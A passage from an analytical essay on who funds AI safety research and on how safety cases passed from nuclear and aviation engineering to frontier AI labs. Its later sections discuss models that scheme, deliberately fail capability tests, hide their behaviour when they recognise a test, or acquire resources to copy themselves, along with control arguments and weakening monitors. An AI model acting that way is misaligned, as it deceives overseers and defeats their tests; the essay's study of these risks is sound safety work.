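| Lloyd's Register Foundation, York | £1.3 million ($1.7 million) | Average year, 2017–2028 |
| UL, Northwestern | $2.3 million | Average year, for three years from 2022 |
| DNV, York | £190,000 ($0.3 million) | Average year, for four years from 2025 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | One round of grants |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | 2025 |
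| Coefficient Giving, same purposes | Over $1 billion | 2026, expected |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the certifiers' grants all went through universities, while much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to non-profits, and some pays for security or training people. The Alignment Project is a better comparison for academic research. Its £27 million is about twice what Lloyd's Register Foundation is giving York over 11 years.

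Other philanthropists add to the total. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025 and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million in 2026, though some of this money may go to other causes.

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money is for the institute's own work and isn't a fund for academics. But that work includes testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, so the government is putting far more into auditable questions than certifiers are. A British academic who takes up testing might easily be following the government's priorities rather than the certifiers'.

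A funder can support theory and auditable questions at once, as another British agency, ARIA, does. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its Safeguarded AI programme pays for experts in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. An outsider could check such a proof more confidently than most test results.

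National science agencies are harder to place in the table because safety research can be part of a grant for robotics, security or machine learning in general. UK Research and Innovation, for example, funds York's doctoral centre as part of a wider AI programme and helps fund the Alignment Project.

AI companies, which employ their own alignment researchers, may have the largest safety budgets, but these are hard to measure because a company can count the same engineer as working on safety or on the product. OpenAI's outside gift of $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is more than the three certifiers' combined spending on grants in an average year.

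### The most that certifiers could displace

If a university researcher costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, the certifiers' $4.3 million would pay for about 29 people. If all of them would otherwise have worked on alignment, the field would have about 29 fewer researchers. By comparison, one alignment non-profit, Resolution, aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

The funding probably drew far fewer than 29 people away from alignment, since most of the recipients were engineers, roboticists or people who study AI's effects on its users. If one in ten would otherwise have gone into alignment, the field would have lost about three people.

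The estimate could also be too low because it leaves out certifiers whose grants are harder to trace, and the public money that certifiers' grants may attract. Even if these made the real total five times as large, or about $21 million a year, it would still be only about 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

A small grant could also redirect a professor whose salary the university pays, so it helps to count teams as well as salaries. Even if every one of the 43 certifier-funded projects since 2018 had kept a team away from alignment, that would be fewer teams than the 60 The Alignment Project funded in a single round.

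Losing a few teams would also matter less if others were ready to replace them. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If ten of the winners had taken a certifier's money instead, the fund could have turned to the 41 unfunded teams on the shortlist. Some of those would have been weaker, but the institute had judged them good enough to submit a full application.

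This argument holds while alignment has more good applicants than money, and that may be changing. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the challenge for non-profits is now how to turn more capital into progress on safety. If experienced people become scarcer than money, losing one will harm the field more than their salary suggests. Alignment funders could offer more to keep them, though. Resolution says it pays well above academic norms, and it has at least $108 million to spend, about four times the total that the three certifiers have promised York and Northwestern since 2017.

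### One department or one country

A grant that is a tiny share of world funding can be large for one department. Lloyd's Register Foundation's average yearly grant to York would pay for about 12 researchers at about £110,000 each. But these posts displace alignment research only if they use resources that the university would otherwise have given to it, such as its own money, permanent posts or supervisors' time.

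York put £2 million of its own into the first programme, which ran for about six years, enough to employ roughly three researchers each year. This is the clearest upper limit on the cash the partnership could have taken from other subjects at York, though the university has a long history in safety engineering and might have spent the money on it anyway.

Supervisors' time could matter more. In a hypothetical department, six professors are willing to supervise either subject, and each takes one new doctoral student a year. Without a certifier's funding, three of the six students would study alignment. If a certifier pays for four of the places, at most two are left for alignment. The department then trains at least one fewer alignment researcher every year, although its income has gone up. If the grant also pays for another supervisor, the loss may disappear.

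The same reasoning applies to a country with few AI safety researchers. If a country spent £3 million a year on university AI safety research, a certifier's £1.3 million would make up 30% of the new total. The numbers can be small even in Canada, which has its own AI safety institute. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that a Canadian government-backed programme was paying for four researchers' projects under the Alignment Project. If two of them had taken a certifier's money to work on robots instead, that group would have halved.

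How long funding lasts may matter as much as its size. Lloyd's Register Foundation has committed to York for 11 years. The Alignment Project gave far more in its first round, but the UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The institute had earlier promised a new round in summer 2026. A head of department deciding on a permanent post might reasonably prefer the smaller, steadier sponsor.

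Britain is a plausible place to look for local displacement because certifiers fund a prominent group there. But alignment researchers in Britain have unusually good access to public money, so any effect might be easier to find in a country with one active certifier and no alignment fund.

### Philanthropists and AI companies steer research too

If funding influences what academics study, the largest funders should have the most influence, and they openly want more alignment research. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed about 80 times as much to AI safety as the three certifiers give in an average year. Not all of that money was for alignment, but the net effect of outside funding was very probably to move the field toward the safety of general models.

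Some of this may come from researchers redirecting their work. The Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million and sought people from other disciplines. Its winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. The physicist Eva Silverstein and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli are working on ways to make AI training more predictable. Silverstein had already helped develop the method they will test, so the grant may have changed how that work is used more than what it studies.

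The funders also influenced the projects before the winners were chosen. The institute's staff worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would make a difference. This helps an economist who is new to AI, but it also gives a funder more say in a project than DNV or UL would have if they only chose between finished proposals. The funders included OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, which can use research that makes models more controllable, much as a certifier can use a better test.

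Depending on one funder is also risky. Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, and the two went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. That speed is valuable if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, as Resolution believes. But if Coefficient Giving is wrong about which research is promising, few others can correct the mistake. Coefficient Giving is trying to broaden its own support. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $200 million across all causes from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer.

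Funding for alignment can reduce alignment research in universities. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured academic post to work on alignment at a non-profit, and then helped found Resolution. Resolution also recruited members of the AI Security Institute team that ran the Alignment Project, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Murfet's move would appear as a loss in a count of university papers, and someone looking only at certifiers' grants might blame the grants for it, although he left to do more alignment research.

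## How safety cases passed from certified machines to frontier AI

AI safety researchers borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and by November 2026 OpenAI had introduced it for its most capable models. Alignment researchers can use it to set out a claim so that outsiders can look for weak points. They still have to find the evidence, which is hardest for a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. Safety engineers at York, partly funded by a certifier's foundation, have begun to write about deceptive AI. In this case, work on auditable questions seems to have helped alignment research more than it competed with it.

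### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil producers and the railways followed after fatal accidents, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators moved from checking compliance with detailed rules, which could lag behind new technology, to setting goals and asking each company to argue that its system met them. Assessors therefore have to judge whether an argument holds, as well as whether a product complies with a rule.

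York's guidance for machine learning, known as AMLAS, has six stages. In this illustration, with invented details, a team follows them for software that spots pedestrians for a self-driving car:

1. *Scope.* The hazard is that the car hits someone its software failed to detect. The team works out what the detector must do to prevent this, given the car's speed and brakes.
2. *Safety requirements.* The team turns that into a number, such as missing no more than one in 1,000 pedestrians within 50 metres on city streets.
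3. *Data.* The team argues that its pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They should include children, wheelchair users and people half hidden by parked cars.
4. *Training.* The team justifies its choices, such as penalising a missed person more heavily than a false alarm.
5. *Verification.* Testers try the detector on pictures that the team kept out of training, including some with haze or blur.
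6. *Deployment.* Engineers check the detector in the car, with its real camera, and decide what the car should do in conditions they haven't tested.

Stage 5 can require millions of tests. If the detector misses a share p of pedestrians, its chance of passing n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is no higher than one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 tests without a miss, and for one in a million it needs about three million. The calculation also assumes that the test pictures resemble what the car will encounter, so the team would learn little about fog from 3,000 sunny photographs.

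Following the stages can also improve the design. York researchers tried this with software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version recommended a large, sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The team changed one of the software's inputs and what the training penalised, and the figure fell to 8%. That is still more than twice the doctors' rate, so someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

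### What changes when a model has no fixed use

Engineers find it hard to list the hazards of even a simple part when they don't know where it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a flat electric motor that one of them had advised on. A car maker might fit one to each wheel, or only to the rear axle, and analysing every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car. A general AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

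*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, started instead from what an advanced model might be capable of, and grouped the arguments a developer could make into four kinds.

| Argument | What the developer claims | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | A later model is more capable, or the tests missed an ability |
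| Control | Existing safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | The model finds a way around them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | It behaves as intended only in tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model safe | The adviser has the same flaw as the model |

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three, and the paper concludes that strong arguments that such systems are safe will probably require research advances. An honest attempt to write a safety case can therefore show alignment researchers what they still need to discover.

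One of the three highest-rated arguments relies on models reasoning in text that people can read, and this evidence may be getting weaker. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that people's ability to monitor the most capable models is "degrading". A developer may therefore be unable to reuse an argument that was sound for its previous model.

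### How the method reached OpenAI

Clymer's team justified borrowing safety cases for AI partly by pointing to six British industries that use them, and cited a 2016 review as evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) cites the same review, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes both passages. Two of the review's five authors, Ibrahim Habli and Timothy Kelly, were safety engineers at York. The review came out two years before York's first programme with Lloyd's Register Foundation began, so that programme can't have paid for it.

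The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research subject in 2024. Its researchers used Clymer's categories to write a template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks, and a sketch of a control argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to the new work when they included safety cases in their safety policies. Also in 2024, sixteen researchers, including Clymer, Tomek Korbak and Apollo Research founding member Mikita Balesni, published a paper on safety cases for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. None of the sixteen co-wrote York's 2025 or 2026 papers on safety cases.

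Korbak and Balesni then took their knowledge to OpenAI, as did Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the AI Security Institute. Wang returned to the company in 2025 and co-led its safety cases programme. OpenAI dismissed all three in October 2026. The three dispute the reasons in a letter, but they have little motive to misdescribe their old jobs to the people who oversaw them. They came to OpenAI by way of a government institute and a non-profit evaluator, and certifiers played no visible part in their moves.

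OpenAI had previously reported on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and how well its safeguards worked, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

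OpenAI's September guidelines call for a safety case before a major training run starts or continues, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues AI training safety guidelines"). The case covers how the company trains, contains and monitors the model. A colleague from outside the training team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

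York's engineers, in turn, borrowed from frontier AI researchers. The BIG Argument, by Habli and colleagues, redraws Clymer's scheme in the diagrams safety engineers use and makes it one of four linked parts. The other three cover the ethics of using a system, the safety of the whole system, and the safety of models built for one purpose. York's John McDermid also co-wrote, with many others, the *International AI Safety Report*, which relies on both 2024 papers to define safety cases. Lloyd's Register Foundation and the British government's research funder both supported the BIG Argument, another sign that a certifier's money has not limited York's engineers to work on robots.

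### Why York's engineers want to judge risk in context

McDermid and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a risk properly without knowing the context, and give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person, while in a factory the most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to disable its autonomy before they approach. An assessor who knew only the robot's strength could not choose between these protections.

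They apply the same reasoning to tests of language models. Attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards may succeed in tens of percent of trials, whereas engineers often aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations. A successful trick matters much less if the model recommends films than if it plans a ship's route.

But context matters more for some dangers than for others. McDermid and colleagues compare some of the capabilities that worry AI companies, such as a model acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the fuel and hydraulic lines. Engineers treat such failures as a special category because the damage could spread so far. In the BIG Argument, Habli and colleagues concede that a model that hides its behaviour during tests is a concern in any context. They want developers to establish with high confidence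 that a model doesn't do this, which brings York close to alignment researchers on the question that matters most to them.

McDermid and colleagues at York disagree most sharply with Clymer's scheme over deference, the argument that relies on one AI's judgment that another is safe. They fear a common mode failure, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time. If two AI advisers each miss one dangerous model in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if the same training data gave them the same blind spot, both could miss the same one in 100, so the second adviser would add no protection.

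McDermid and colleagues also compare deference to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for every possible program. This objection is weaker because an adviser does not have to judge every possible model, and people often prove things about particular programs. The concern about shared training data is more practical, and developers can reduce it by using a different model trained on different data.

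Alignment researchers already use AI systems to check other AI systems. In a method called debate, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, one system defends its answer against another's challenges, and a person judges which system won. The second system is often a copy of the first, so York's objection applies too, because both may overlook the same flaw. But the person can reject a bad defence, so debate requires less trust in an AI than deference does.

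McDermid and colleagues ask alignment researchers and safety engineers to do research together. Alignment researchers have identified general ways that AI goes wrong, such as failing when conditions differ from those in training. Safety engineers could turn these into specific questions, such as whether a self-driving car trained in France would misread a German road sign. They already have a method for this. They go through a system part by part and ask what would happen if each part produced too much, the wrong thing or nothing. They do most of this by hand, which would be far too slow for a general model, so the proposal also needs new software.

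### What engineers think the frontier papers left out

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers adopted the idea of a safety case without enough of the method. In one case they examined, the writers claimed that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and put evidence directly beneath the claim, without arguing that the evidence justified it. A model might fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it chose to fail. These explanations have different consequences, and a reader who has only the score can't tell which is right.

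Their other main complaint is that the frontier papers focus on the decision to release a finished model. Safety engineers start a case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of the choices its engineers made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. This is the strongest argument for the engineers' approach to alignment, because training itself may teach a model to deceive. OpenAI's September guidelines require an argument before training continues, so they fit this approach better than the 2024 papers did.

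Feakins and colleagues also wrote an example safety case that covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Its top claim, that the system will not lead to a catastrophe, rests on claims about what the developer did during training, at release and afterwards. Nearly all the evidence comes from AI safety research, including a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The engineers' structure therefore gives alignment research a use but cannot replace it. Because the two kinds of work complement each other here, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives no reason to expect one to crowd out the other.

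The example also exposes a difficulty in the engineers' own method. British safety regulation generally requires companies to reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues note that if the possible harm is human extinction, its severity appears to be infinite. Any chance above zero would then seem to justify unlimited effort, so a company following the principle would never reach a point where it could stop. They still recommend the principle, but someone has to decide how to weigh an extreme harm, which engineering alone cannot determine.

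York's researchers also disagree on some points. McDermid and colleagues saw merit in Clymer's proposal that a separate team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. A year later, Feakins and colleagues objected that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases. Habli co-wrote both papers. OpenAI's dissenting report puts something like Clymer's proposal into practice.

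The record of safety cases in other industries is a weak reason to adopt them. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation is lacking, and say that industries have adopted them because they look sensible. A review of the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 showed that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and it resembles the decoupling that Michael Power describes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives a better reason, that writing out an explicit argument helps people find mistakes in their thinking about risk. This could be true even if no other industry had used safety cases.

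### A model that behaves well only when tested

Critics of safety cases for frontier AI worry that requiring people to produce a finished argument harms their reasoning. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues quote, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team that needs approval has a reason to choose the argument it can complete soonest. That will often be the argument that a model is unable to perform a dangerous task, because testers can check this much more easily than whether the model would choose to perform it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour a broad definition of AI safety, also call it unfortunate that people habitually treat the field as a branch of safety engineering.

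The pedestrian detector shows why a deceptive model is a different problem. The detector has no way to tell a test picture from a real street and change its behaviour to suit. A capable language model might. Suppose an assessor begins with a 10% suspicion that a model is deceptive. An honest model passes every test, while a deceptive one misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, which happens in a share q of tests. After n passes in a row, the chance that the model is deceptive is:

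0.1(1 − q)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ]

| Share of tests that a deceptive model fails to recognise | Chance that the model is deceptive after 300 passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 8% |
| None | 10% |

In the last row, three million passes would be no more reassuring than 300. The same problem affects the fall in scheming from over 10% to under 1%, because the true improvement could be smaller if the new training also made the model better at recognising tests.

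This is a strong objection to a safety case built only on good behaviour, but engineers can use other evidence. Feakins and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's inner workings and about whether its training rewarded deception. In a control argument, engineers can assume that the model is deceptive and examine whether the safeguards would still hold. Researchers can also study how often models recognise tests, and OpenAI asks staff in its guidelines to track models that recognise tests and behave differently in them. None of this is easy to audit yet. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it in any text that people can read, and researchers are still learning how to interpret models' inner workings.

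The engineers' position is therefore strongest on questions such as whether a model's containment works, whether alarms go off in time and whether an argument has a missing step, while the critics' is strongest on whether a model would keep behaving well once it had a real opportunity to do harm. A company could satisfy every demand for evidence on the engineers' questions and still know little about how its model would behave given that opportunity.

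Safety engineers can show such a gap in York's diagrams by marking a claim as "undeveloped", meaning that it still needs support. A developer could include the claim that its model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and mark that claim as undeveloped. Reviewers would then see that the case was incomplete, though they would still have to be willing to stop the project. At OpenAI, the senior leaders who can stop a project work for the company that wants to train the model.
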